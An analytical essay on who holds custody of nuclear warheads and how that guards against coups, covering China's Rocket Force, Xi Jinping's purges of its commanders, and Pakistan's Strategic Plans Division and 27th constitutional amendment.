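The commission took direct charge of China's missile force in 1967, a year after China created it, according to Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019), which draws largely on Chinese military textbooks, histories and newspapers. Regional commands pass operational orders to the army, navy and air force. They can also direct conventional missile units, but only the commission can direct nuclear ones.

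A nuclear order would probably go from the commission's operations centre to the headquarters of the missile force, called the Second Artillery until 2016 and now the Rocket Force. Headquarters would pass it to a missile base, a regional command with several brigades, and the base would pass it down to the launch crews. An automated network also lets headquarters skip the base and send the order straight to a brigade or launch company, so a disloyal base commander could not block it.

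Xi Jinping leads the party and chairs the commission, where the chairman has the final say. It is unclear whether he could order nuclear use alone. Cunningham writes that the commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party, must both authorise any alert or use. Bruno Tertrais says only that a combination of senior party and military leaders would seem to decide. The legal rules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Standing Committee's consent is a real check on the chairman or a formality.

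The party also has an officer in each unit, the political commissar, whose standing equals the military commander's. Both sit on a party committee that makes the main decisions. A commander who wanted to misuse his weapons would have to win over the commissar or get rid of him. The warhead base had its own commissar from its first years.

But commissars are also army officers, and they don't always calm political conflict. Stokes writes that commissars were largely responsible for spreading the political struggle into the army during the Cultural Revolution. In 2023 the leadership removed the missile force's commander and commissar together, which suggests it did not trust one to check the other.

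### From the mountain to the missile

The organisation that keeps the warheads is older than the missile force. In 1958 Mao Zedong had staff from an infantry school look for storage sites, and the army finished the first storage tunnel, in Qinghai province, in 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test. The Central Military Commission did not make the unit in charge, 22 Base, part of the missile force until 1979. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the Rocket Force base that oversees the central stockpile as Base 67, which is almost certainly 22 Base under a new number.

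By 1969 the base had begun moving its main store to Taibai County, in the Qinling mountains of Shaanxi province. According to Stokes, a battalion guards the perimeter, and the depot has video and infrared surveillance, fingerprint checks and a computerised record of its warheads. The base's engineers inspect the warheads and work with their designers to extend their service life. The base also trains people from the missile bases to store and assemble warheads and attach them to missiles. Cunningham notes that the depot has the same rank as a missile base, so its commander does not take orders from the officers whose missiles he would arm.

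The Rocket Force has six bases that operate missiles, spread across the country, and each has a smaller warhead store run by "equipment inspection" units. A transport regiment from the central base moves warheads between Taibai and the regional stores by rail and road, under armed escort. Stokes believes that only a handful stay at any regional store for long. The system therefore depends on the railways, where warheads are most vulnerable.

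The regional base then sends the warheads to its missile brigades. Stokes writes that warheads are mated to missiles only when the commission has raised readiness, and perhaps occasionally in training. Kristensen and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that brigade personnel would fit the warheads at China's new missile silos, while other brigades would have theirs fitted at base level. A Chinese silo brigade may therefore handle warheads one step earlier than a Russian one.

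Cunningham describes three alert levels. At the first, the normal peacetime level, missiles and warheads are kept apart. At the second, units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the third they are ready to do so. Kristensen and colleagues give a more detailed sequence of six stages. At the fourth, designated base commanders get authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives from the commission. The fifth is a preparatory order with the timing, and the sixth is the formal order. In April 2026 the Chinese government told a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that the commission raises the alert level when the country is under nuclear threat, and that China would strike back if attacked.

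Stokes and Cunningham seem to disagree about when warheads leave the Taibai depot. Stokes describes regular traffic between Taibai and the regional stores, while Cunningham writes that the depot is allowed to send warheads to missile units only after the commission and the Politburo order a higher alert. Both could be right if the army rotates a few warheads through the regional stores in peacetime but needs the leaders' order to send them to missile units.

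### Coup-proofing, safety or no first use?

Since 1979 the commander of the missile force has outranked both the officers who keep the warheads and the officers who would fire them. Chinese custody is therefore not a form of counterbalancing, but it does restrain everyone below the force commander, because a brigade commander normally has no warheads and a missile base commander has very few.

Central storage also protects Beijing if it loses control of a province, a danger that must have seemed real after factions fought near the Qinghai store in 1967. Stokes suggests that this fighting may have prompted the move to Taibai, and more generally that the Cultural Revolution led China to put the security of its warheads ahead of their readiness. But he gives other possible reasons for the move: Taibai had been a candidate site since 1958, it was farther from the Soviet border at a time when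 a Soviet attack looked possible, and the growing missile force may have needed a larger depot. He says there is too little information to establish which reasons mattered.

Mao had more to fear from the top of the army. In October 1969 the defence minister, Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, put the armed forces on alert, apparently without asking him. Stokes writes that the move "infuriated Mao", who relied on the army to keep him in power, and that others saw it as close to a coup. The two men were rivals until Lin died in a plane crash in 1971. By some accounts, Lin's order included the nuclear missiles, although Cunningham reports that Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist, objects that the force was weak and its missiles could not reach a Soviet city. Separate custody would have done little to protect Mao from Lin, who was running the whole army's affairs, much like Dmitry Yazov in 1991.

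The later history fits a political motive somewhat better. If the leaders kept warheads from the missile force because they feared disorder, they should have given up control once the disorder passed, and they did transfer the warhead base to the missile force three years after the Cultural Revolution ended. But the missile force was also becoming more capable then. Chinese strategists generally agree that by 1984 it could launch nuclear weapons without help from the rest of the army. The commission may have transferred the base because it thought the force was ready to look after warheads.

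Better evidence comes from China's decision to keep warheads apart from missiles after it probably acquired coded locks. Until the 1990s the missile force relied mainly on separation to prevent an unauthorised launch. Chinese weapons scientists then asked the United States for help with locks and did not get it, and Cunningham thinks that China developed its own, got Russian help, or both. She argues that the locks made separation redundant, yet the army kept it even though it makes the force more vulnerable to a disarming strike. She attributes this to Chinese leaders' long-standing preference for strict control over strategic weapons, including non-nuclear ones. This points to a motive beyond the technical one, but little is publicly known about the locks, and if they are unreliable, the leaders would have an ordinary safety reason to keep warheads and missiles apart.

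Concern for safety is a plausible motive. In a 2010 paper summarised in Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010), Stokes attributed the special handling of warheads to their political significance and the consequences of an accident or unauthorised use. But safety better explains why China wants specialists to look after the warheads than why it keeps those specialists so far from the missiles. Separation has also made some of the technical work harder. In 1991 analysts in the missile force complained that launch battalions had too little training with live warheads and that few of the engineers responsible for warhead reliability had ever inspected one. From 2006 the warhead base hired designers and other specialists from at least ten institutes to help.

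China's no-first-use policy makes it practical to store warheads apart from missiles. Kristensen and colleagues argue that an attack on China would probably follow a period of tension in which the army could mount the warheads on missiles. They add that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. But such a policy does not require separate storage, as the Soviet Union's armed silo missiles showed.

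Chinese leaders most likely stored warheads apart from missiles because they wanted tight control over everyone below them, and no first use allowed this with little military disadvantage. Separate storage gives them some protection against a rebellious brigade or province, much less against a conspiracy that includes the commander of the missile force, and almost none against one inside the commission.

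The Washington Times (2019) published a reply to Cunningham that called this whole account "almost certainly wrong", arguing that China hides its nuclear plans behind disinformation and that Western scholars rely on what it publishes. The objection is fair for details such as the depot's internal organisation, which outsiders know mostly from Chinese military newspapers. It is less persuasive about the separation of warheads from missiles, because the Pentagon, which has its own intelligence, wrote in 2024 that part of the force keeps its launchers, missiles and warheads apart in peacetime, while another part is at heightened readiness.

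### More warheads, and more of them near missiles

Stokes suggested in 2013 that centralised storage might lead China to prefer a small arsenal, and he saw no clear sign of a significant increase. The arsenal has since grown quickly. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated about 600 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) and about 620 in 2026. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) puts the number in the low 600s.

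Warhead production has slowed, but the Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. American forecasts about China have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted a little over 200.

Nearly all of the 620 warheads are probably in storage. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues 2026) estimates that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026, roughly 5% of the stockpile, compared with more than a third in Russia. The article attaches "considerable uncertainty" to the figure, which rests partly on American intelligence claims about land-based missiles during exercises and partly on private remarks by American officials about submarines.

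New silos could quickly change the proportion of warheads stored apart from missiles. China is building about 350, 320 of them for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch faster than the older liquid-fuel type. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the 320 already contain missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of loading on that scale, but they accept they could have missed it. They also cannot reproduce the Pentagon's warhead total unless they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

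Nobody outside China knows whether the silo missiles carry warheads in peacetime. If the army installed the roughly 150 warheads that researchers assign to these missiles, the share of the arsenal on missiles would rise from about 5% to between a quarter and a third. The army might instead keep the warheads nearby. Two of the three large silo fields, Hami and Yumen, have underground complexes, finished or under construction, that might be warhead stores.

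China also has six missile submarines, each with twelve missiles. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines carry nuclear warheads on their intermittent patrols, but nobody has confirmed this. If they do, one patrol would account for about a third of the 34 warheads. The navy commands the submarines, but it is not known who looks after their warheads. If the Rocket Force's base supplies them, one service would keep the warheads and another would use them. For land-based missiles, the same service has done both since 1979. The question of custody also applies to the estimated 20 warheads assigned to the air force's bombers.

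Early warning has developed faster than Cunningham expected. In 2019 she thought China was about a decade away from an operational network of satellites that could detect a missile launch. By early 2025 China probably had five such satellites, according to the Pentagon. The Pentagon believes China is working towards what Chinese writers call an early warning counterstrike, in which China would launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads land. It judged that China "probably made progress" on this in 2024, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*.

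Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that the nuclear section is shorter than in earlier years because the Pentagon now concentrates on new information. The Pentagon may therefore still stand by its 2024 statement about separate storage, even if it has not repeated it. Kristensen and colleagues also think the same silos and satellites could serve a force that waits for an attack, since they would let China disperse and prepare its missiles in a crisis.

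### What higher readiness does to the commission's control

While the warheads are in Shaanxi, a rebellious brigade at Hami, well over 1,000 kilometres away, would have to get them sent there before it had a nuclear weapon. That would take time and involve the depot, the transport regiment and the railways, and the commission would have a good chance of noticing. If the warheads were in a tunnel beside the silos, the rebels would need to win over or overpower only one guard unit. If the warheads were already on the missiles, only locks and launch procedures would stop the rebels from using them. Readier forces do have one security advantage, since fewer warheads travel by train.

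Under launch on warning, commission members would have only minutes to decide. They could not consult the Politburo Standing Committee at length, and a small group or the chairman alone would probably have to act. Launch on warning would also need crews who obey immediately, whereas protection against a coup benefits from people who stop to question an unusual order. In an exercise in November 2021, officers told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch on the spot. Kristensen and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this was a nuclear unit. A commission that insists on strict control would not want a nuclear battalion to improvise like this.

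Chinese writers disagree about whether launch on warning is wise. Cunningham cites Chinese military works, including two books titled *The Science of Military Strategy* (2013 and 2015), that indicate China could adopt it. Some Chinese strategists dispute that it would be compatible with no first use, because China would fire before any nuclear weapon had exploded on its territory. Others worry about false alarms, since leaders would have little time to discover that a warning was mistaken.

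Cunningham reports that Chinese experts see both advantages and drawbacks in applying the land practice to submarines, and Wu argues that the navy cannot simply adopt it. If a land-based missile unit loses contact with its superiors, an officer can bring it the order in person. Nobody can do that for a submarine on patrol, so Chinese leaders may have to consider authorising its crew in advance to launch if communications fail. Cunningham found no evidence that they have given any commander such authority.

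## China's purges of its missile commanders

Storing warheads apart from missiles restrains a Chinese brigade commander, but not the commander of the Rocket Force, who is in charge of both the depots and the brigades. Xi Jinping has purged officers at that level. Purges are another coup-proofing measure, but each new commander of the Rocket Force takes over the same warheads and missiles as the man he replaces.

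### From the Rocket Force to the top of the army

On 31 July 2023 Chinese state media announced that the Rocket Force had a new commander and a new political commissar, neither of them a missile officer. The commander, Wang Houbin, had been deputy commander of the navy, and the commissar, Xu Xisheng, came from the air force. Xinhua, the state news agency, did not say what had happened to the previous commander, Li Yuchao. According to TRT World's *'The purge'*, the South China Morning Post had by then reported, citing military sources, that the Central Military Commission's anti-corruption unit was investigating Li and at least two deputies.

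Defence minister Li Shangfu, who also sat on the commission, disappeared from public view a month later and lost his post in October. He had previously run the commission's department for developing and buying weapons. In December the national legislature removed nine senior officers, including former commanders and deputy commanders of the Rocket Force, according to Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals*. On 7 May 2026 a military court convicted Li of taking and offering bribes, and his predecessor as minister, Wei Fenghe, of taking them. Wei had been the Rocket Force's first commander. Gokce (2026), in *China's 2 ex-defense chiefs given suspended death sentence over graft*, reports that both received death sentences with a two-year reprieve, which in practice means life in prison.

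On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled nine senior officers. They included Miao Hua, who had run the Central Military Commission's political work until his suspension in 2024, and He Weidong. According to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*, He was the first serving vice-chairman of the commission known to have been expelled from both the party and the armed forces. China Daily also listed Wang Houbin, the outsider who had taken over the Rocket Force little more than two years earlier.

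On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission and supposedly Xi's closest military ally, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The party leadership expelled both from the party and the armed forces on 21 September, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). In late October the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including 16 military men. The commission has shrunk from seven members in 2022 to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who ran the military's anti-corruption work.

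The authorities usually isolate a general well before they announce anything. He Weidong had been out of sight for seven months when the party expelled him. Zhang Youxia's case seems to have moved faster, since unnamed sources say he was detained on 19 January, five days before the announcement. A purge can provoke the coup that the ruler fears, and isolating generals early gives them little chance to rally support.

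### Bribes, factions, leaks and faulty missiles

Procurement corruption is the explanation with the most official evidence. In late July 2023, days before the Rocket Force's leadership changed, the department that buys China's weapons opened a crackdown on abuses going back years. Both convicted ministers had taken bribes, and one of them had run that department. In August 2026 the armed forces were still asking the public for tips about Rocket Force contracts, from building work to food and medical equipment. The officials expelled in October included former heads of China's two main state missile makers, according to Freedom Bunker's blog post *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), which cites Bloomberg's tally.

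The convictions are weaker evidence than they would be in a country with independent courts. Tibetan Review's *Two former Defence ministers of China face life in jail without parole* (2026) notes that Xinhua's statement on the verdicts was two paragraphs long and gave no sums. Even if every charge is true, bribery may not explain why the party chose these men, since corruption seems to have been widespread and the leaders had to decide whom to pursue. Old missile contracts also can't easily explain the fall of Wang Houbin, who was a naval officer until 2023. In *Replacement Removed*, a note for the US Naval War College, Erickson and Sharman (2025) doubt that the official charge of financial crimes is the full story. They point to Wang's ties to Miao Hua and to factional rivalry between the services.

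Factional loyalty fits the October 2025 expulsions better. Many of the expelled officers had served in the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, or in the military region that preceded it, and CNA describes both as long linked to He and Miao. *Cronyism and Failed Promotions* (Tang 2025) emphasises abuses in the promotion system. A general who hands out promotions gains subordinates who owe their careers to him instead of to Xi. None of the published charges mentions a coup, but a ruler could reasonably see that loyalty as a danger even if nobody was planning one.

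The charges against Zhang Youxia were more openly political. The army's newspaper accused him and Liu of undermining the "chairman responsibility system", which gives Xi the final say over the armed forces, according to The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026). The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* reported that the leadership accused the two men in September of disloyalty and of forming "cliques and factions". No known Soviet document comes this close to giving distrust of generals as a motive. But the party has not described any specific act by Zhang, and "disloyalty" could mean anything from ignoring an instruction to plotting against Xi.

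The claim that Zhang gave nuclear secrets to the United States has much less support. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report of January 2026, and NDTV's *Behind China's Military Purge* repeats it without naming anyone who could confirm it. The published charges against Zhang do not mention leaks. In 2024 the party accused Wei Fenghe of having "lost his chastity", but the court convicted him only of bribery. LatestLY's *China Sentences Former Defence Ministers Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu to Death* says the phrase is often read as betraying the party or being compromised by hostile forces. The government might well hide a spying case, so the absence of a leak charge does not disprove the claim. If there was a leak, separate custody would not have prevented it, because an official in Beijing can pass on nuclear data without access to warheads.

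The remaining explanation is that Xi discovered the missiles might not work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and whole fields of silos in Xinjiang with lids that kept missiles from launching effectively. The report cited unnamed officials and did not identify the type of missile. The claim about water is doubtful for most of the new silos, which are for solid-fuel missiles. Manufacturers cast solid propellant inside the missile, so water could have replaced fuel only in the older liquid-fuel type. The claim about the lids is more plausible, and one would expect corrupt contracts to produce faulty lids. Faulty lids would also have shown Xi that his officers were hiding the state of the force from him.

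No single explanation fits every stage of the purge. Procurement fraud, perhaps combined with doubts about the missiles, best explains the 2023 purges, which mostly removed men from the Rocket Force and the purchasing system. Promotion networks better explain those of October 2025. The purge of Zhang Youxia looks most like a dispute over authority, although the official charges combined political offences with corruption and outsiders cannot tell which came first.

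### Why the party does the checking

A ruler who used counterbalancing would have a second army or a secret police watch the missile commanders. China's closest equivalent to a second army is the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security. It has answered to the Central Military Commission since 2018, so it is not an independent check on the army. Its former commander, Wang Chunning, was one of the nine men expelled in October 2025. A rival service reporting directly to Xi would also go against the party's principle of commanding all its armed forces through one commission.

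The party instead relies on investigators inside the armed forces. The Central Military Commission has its own discipline inspection commission, which enforces party rules on officers, and a supervision body under the same head. Their investigation of the nine officers needed approval from both the Central Committee and the Central Military Commission, according to Xinhua's *China expels 9 senior officials, former officials from CPC, military* (2025). Zhang Shengmin, who led the military's investigators, was also a deputy head of the commission that polices the whole party, according to Geopolitechs' *A Quick Reading of the CCP Four Plenary Session Communiqués*. This gave party leaders a source of information about the army that did not depend on its commanders.

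These investigators do not guard warheads, so they cannot refuse to release one. Like the KGB officers who watched the Soviet depots, they help prevent a coup only if they discover a commander's disloyalty before he acts.

Someone must also check the investigators. Zhang Shengmin ran the missile force's political department in 2014, according to The Young Reporter (2025), a student newspaper in Hong Kong, so he is not a complete outsider to the force. He is now the commission's only vice-chairman and, since October, the only soldier in the Politburo, the party's leadership body. By July 2026 his old job had gone to Zhang Shuguang, whom Xi promoted to general that month. Zhang Shuguang had spent many years in the military's discipline work, according to ECNS's *Two senior PLA officers promoted to rank of general* (2026). Different officers now run the army and investigate it, but Zhang Shengmin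 is still the new investigator's superior, and it is hard to imagine an inquiry into him that Xi did not personally order.

Appointing outsiders is another way to keep control. Officers from the navy and air force have few friends among the missile commanders beneath them, which makes it harder to organise a conspiracy and easier to dismiss people. They also know less about missiles, so a subordinate could more easily hide a faulty silo from them. Another weakness is that an outsider with no network in his new service may still have a patron elsewhere. If Erickson and Sharman are right, Wang Houbin's patron before his fall was Miao Hua.

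Xi has continued to appoint outsiders despite this. Han Shengyan, who commands the theatre that defends Beijing, and Yang Zhibin, who commands the one facing Taiwan, both come from the air force. Han's appointment matters more for a coup, because troops around the capital could do more to help or stop one than a missile brigade in Xinjiang could.

### Readiness and control

The purge has removed many of the people who would run a war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, counted more than 100 senior officers removed between 2022 and February 2026, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). The South China Morning Post reported about 30 generals under investigation since 2023 and another nine missing from public view, according to UA.News' *Likely new PLA theatre chiefs spotted at China’s plenum*. The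 counts differ partly because they cover different ranks. UA.News also reports that the Post tried to identify each theatre's current commander from the badges that generals wore at the October meeting. The government had not announced several of the appointments, so some of these men may only be acting commanders.

Analysts at the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, think the losses raise serious questions about leadership and combat readiness, even though China keeps unveiling formidable new equipment (Antena 3, *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri*, citing a BBC report). Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may also avoid decisions or hide problems they could be blamed for. That would be a serious handicap for a force that may be moving towards launch on warning.

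The purges probably have their greatest effect on the Central Military Commission, which apparently has to approve any launch. When it had seven members, the commission could include several generals who understood missile operations and might object to a bad order. It now consists of Xi and a general who has spent his career in political and disciplinary work. A conspiracy inside the commission is therefore very unlikely, but Xi would also have less expert advice if he received a false alarm.

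Some evidence suggests that the forces still function. In September 2024, more than a year into the purge, the Rocket Force fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. In July 2026 a nuclear submarine did the same, according to The Indian Express' *What 3 new developments in China's military and space sectors reveal*. Two successful launches are weak evidence about the condition of hundreds of silos, though, because an army can choose and prepare the missile it tests. If the procurement charges are true, removing the men who bought bad equipment should eventually make the force more reliable, but the purge weakens it first, while new commanders are still learning their jobs.

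Others see the removals as a sign of Xi's strength. Chatham House's *China's leaders' meeting confirms Xi's authority* (2025) reached that conclusion after the October 2025 expulsions. The case for it grew stronger three months later, when Xi brought down Zhang, the country's top general, without visible resistance, which rulers who are losing control of their armies usually cannot do. Outsiders might have missed some resistance because Chinese politics is so secretive, but a failed attempt to protect Zhang would still show that Xi had won.

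Xi's power to dismiss generals does not mean he can trust them. He had promoted many of the men he later purged, including Wang Houbin, whom he brought in after the Rocket Force's previous leaders were removed. Chong Ja Ian of Carnegie China, a research centre, told the BBC that how far the campaign expands will depend more on how secure Xi feels than on any real problem of corruption. In October, Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) credited the party with removing "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military". The session also confirmed the expulsion of 16 more military men.

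The next party congress, due in the second half of 2027, will give a better idea of how far Xi trusts his generals. If he fills the commission's five empty seats and the new members keep their posts, the purge will look like a damaging but successful change of personnel. If he leaves the seats empty, or soon removes the men he appoints, he probably still cannot find generals he trusts with the missiles.

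## Custody by soldiers and by civilians: Pakistan, India and the early United States

Pakistan's army keeps the country's warheads and is also the body most likely to mount a coup. No party controls it as the Communist Party controls China's army. A civilian government in Pakistan has more reason than almost any other to want a custodian outside the army, but no Pakistani government has had one since the country built usable weapons. India and the United States both gave civilians a part in custody, though few people in either country have feared a coup.

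### The division that keeps Pakistan's warheads

The National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, sets Pakistan's nuclear policy and would decide whether to use the weapons. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, manages the warheads. Soldiers run the division, and until late 2025 it belonged to the joint staff headquarters, which coordinated the three armed services. The army, navy and air force each have a strategic command for their own nuclear delivery forces.

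Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who once worked in the division, says that nuclear matters belong exclusively to it. A 2010 law gave the Authority a statutory basis. By Khan's account, the law also gave the division and the joint staff headquarters legal and actual power over nuclear matters, which they exercise "on behalf of the Prime Minister".

The division has its own security force, led by a serving general, to guard laboratories, stores and convoys. Published figures, mostly from Pakistani officials, put the force at about 10,000 in the late 2000s and more than 25,000 a few years later. The division also screens everyone with access to the weapons, checking their finances, families, politics and religious views, and repeats the checks periodically. Pakistan tightened security after two scandals involving scientists. A retired nuclear engineer had met Osama bin Laden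 in 2001, and the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology abroad. The screening is therefore designed to find a technician who sympathises with militants or wants money. Officers carry it out, so it is unlikely to detect a general who is disloyal to the prime minister.

Pakistan has long said that it keeps its weapons in separate parts, and the Pentagon judged in 2001 that it probably did. A missile commander would need the division to hand over the components to assemble a working weapon. Samar Mubarakmand, the scientist who led Pakistan's 1998 tests, also said in 2004 that every warhead had a coded lock. Outsiders cannot verify this, but for a civilian government it matters more who has the codes, because the locks do not restrain the army itself if the division has them, as seems likely.

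In the introduction to his book with Sokolski, Bruno Tertrais writes that few people doubt the military would have the final say on nuclear use, whoever chairs the Authority. He notes that the armed forces' leaders sit on the committee that deals with employment of the weapons. Khan calls the military the country's strongest institution and thinks that repeated switches between presidential and parliamentary government have made political control less credible. The prime minister does have some power, however. Nawaz Sharif made the decision to test in May 1998, under heavy pressure from the public and some of his generals.

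### Presidents, prime ministers and army chiefs

General Zia ul-Haq, who had ruled since the 1977 coup, died in a plane crash in August 1988, and elections followed. Control of the nuclear programme stayed with the new president, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, a civil servant who had overseen it for years, and with the army chief, General Mirza Aslam Beg. Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister that December, later complained that they had shut her out and that American officials told her things about the programme that her own side had not. The president dismissed her in August 1990, citing corruption, and there is no good evidence that the nuclear quarrel was the real reason.

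In July 1993, after a long power struggle, the army pushed Ishaq Khan and Sharif, then in his first term as prime minister, to resign together. Ishaq Khan reportedly passed his responsibility for the programme to the army chief, General Abdul Waheed, rather than to an elected politician. Four elected governments held office between 1988 and 1999, and none finished its term. The army was the only institution in place throughout, so it could gain control of the weapons without seizing them.

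In the spring of 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and started a small war with India near the town of Kargil. Sharif flew to Washington on 4 July to ask for help ending it. Bruce Riedel, an American official who was in the room, later wrote that President Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew that his army was preparing nuclear missiles, and that Sharif seemed surprised. General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, denied the story in his memoirs, writing that Pakistan could not yet have delivered a nuclear weapon. He had an obvious interest in denying it, but American intelligence may also have misread ordinary missile movements. Even if it did, a prime minister who knew what his army was doing with its missiles could have answered Clinton's question.

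### The coup of October 1999

On 12 October 1999 Sharif dismissed Musharraf, who was on a flight home from Sri Lanka. Sharif chose Lieutenant General Ziauddin Butt as the new army chief. Butt was the head of Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main intelligence agency. The senior generals refused to obey him. Within hours their troops had taken the prime minister's house, the state television station and the airport at Karachi, where Musharraf's plane was waiting to land.

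Sharif had tried to use the head of a security service against the army, as the logic of counterbalancing suggests. But ISI was not a real counterweight, because it drew most of its officers from the army and had no troops that could hold a building against an infantry brigade.

The new government gained control of the nuclear weapons without a contest because the officers who already held them followed Musharraf, as did the rest of the army. Musharraf was also chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. A month later, Todd Sechser noted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999) that an Islamabad newspaper had reported in April that the prime minister had final authority over a launch, but he called this authority "merely symbolic" without coded locks. He also warned that such uniform military support for a coup was rare, and that rival factions in a divided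 army would probably clash over the arsenal and might cause an accident. India put its forces on high alert during the coup, so it may have been a greater danger than any fight over warheads inside Pakistan.

Sechser's article also cites American government sources who believed that Pakistan had begun putting warheads on missiles. Their view conflicts with the Pentagon's later judgement about separate components, and with Musharraf's claim that Pakistan could not yet deliver a weapon. It is therefore uncertain how much any officer could have done with the arsenal in October 1999.

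An independent custodian would probably not have saved Sharif. If ISI had guarded the warheads and stayed loyal to Butt, it could have refused to hand them over, but soldiers would still have arrested the prime minister that evening. The plotters needed to control his house, a television studio and an airport, and they could do that without the warheads.

General Musharraf created the National Command Authority, the committee through which civilians are supposed to control the bomb, in February 2000, four months into military rule. Under a 2007 ordinance, the president, then Musharraf, chaired it and the prime minister was vice-chairman, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. Asif Ali Zardari, a civilian, inherited the chair in 2008 and gave it up to the prime minister in November 2009, according to a newspaper report cited by NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation.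 Throughout this period the committee's secretary was General Khalid Kidwai, who headed the Strategic Plans Division.

The power to choose military chiefs moved in the same way, according to the notes to an online text of *The Constitution of Pakistan*. In 2002 Musharraf gave the president discretion to appoint them. From the end of 2003 the president had to consult the prime minister, and since 2010 he has had to act on the prime minister's advice. Civilians gained considerable formal power in these years, but custody of the warheads did not change.

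### What the 27th amendment changed

Pakistan's parliament restructured the top of the military command in November 2025 by passing the 27th amendment to the constitution. Four members voted against it in each house, and President Zardari signed it on 13 November, according to Arab News' *Pakistan president signs into law 27th constitutional amendment* (2025). The amendment makes the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well. It also abolishes the post of chairman of the joint chiefs and creates a commander of the National Strategic Command. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Twenty seventh Amendment Act, 2025* (2025) requires this commander to come from the army. The prime minister appoints him on the army chief's recommendation.

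The *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* gives the commander a three-year term, which the prime minister can renew if the army chief recommends it. No court may question the appointment, and the ordinary retirement age for generals does not apply to the commander.

The post then stood empty for eight months. On 24 July 2026 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz's brother, gave it to Syed Aamer Raza, the army's chief of general staff, and promoted him to full general. Raza is now the army's second most senior officer and outranks the head of ISI, according to The Media Line's *Pakistan Elevates General To Lead New Nuclear Command*. Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?* describes him as a tank officer who has never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the army's missile command.

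Munir seems to have put loyalty ahead of nuclear experience. Raza took over the army corps in Lahore in May 2023, after rioters burned the previous commander's residence and the army sacked that commander. Rana Banerji (2026), in *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief*, thinks Raza's loyalty to Munir at that time helped him get the nuclear post. Banerji used to run the Pakistan desk at India's foreign intelligence agency, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Raza is an outsider to the nuclear force, like the naval officer whom Xi Jinping put in charge of China's missiles.

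The most important change for custody is that one officer now has authority over both the warheads and the missiles. Banerji expects the heads of the Strategic Plans Division and of the army's missile command to report to Raza. The new command also includes the navy's and air force's strategic commands, according to The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026). Before the amendment, the keepers of the warheads reported to the chairman of the joint chiefs, while the missile crews reported to the army chief. This separation was weak because the chairman was usually an army general too, but he and the army chief had separate headquarters. The new commander reports through the army's chain of command, according to *Pakistan Army*, a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

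Both houses of Pakistan's parliament passed two bills on 20 August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). One of them, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), replaces the chairman of the joint chiefs with the army chief throughout the 2010 nuclear law and backdates the change to 27 November 2025. Munir, as army chief, therefore takes over whatever powers the law gave the chairman. The act also gives a seat on the Authority to the strategic commander, whom Munir recommended.

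Analysts disagree about how much this matters. A writer in Asia Times argues that the bills only updated the law, because the federal government still commands the armed forces and the prime minister still chairs the Authority. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) stresses that Munir now has full command of the Strategic Plans Division and is harder to remove than a prime minister. Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to remove him, but only a simple majority to remove a prime minister. His protection comes with his five-star rank, which he keeps for life, so a later army chief without that rank would not have it.

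Both readings are accurate but incomplete. The prime minister has lost no formal nuclear power, and he could not have stopped the army from using its physical control before the amendment either. Officers outside the army chief's chain of command have lost the most. A joint chiefs chairman who distrusted the army chief could at least have told the warhead guards to wait for a proper order. The defence analyst Shireen Mazari told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that putting air force and navy promotions under an army officer could cause lasting resentment. Reserving the nuclear command for the army might cause similar resentment.

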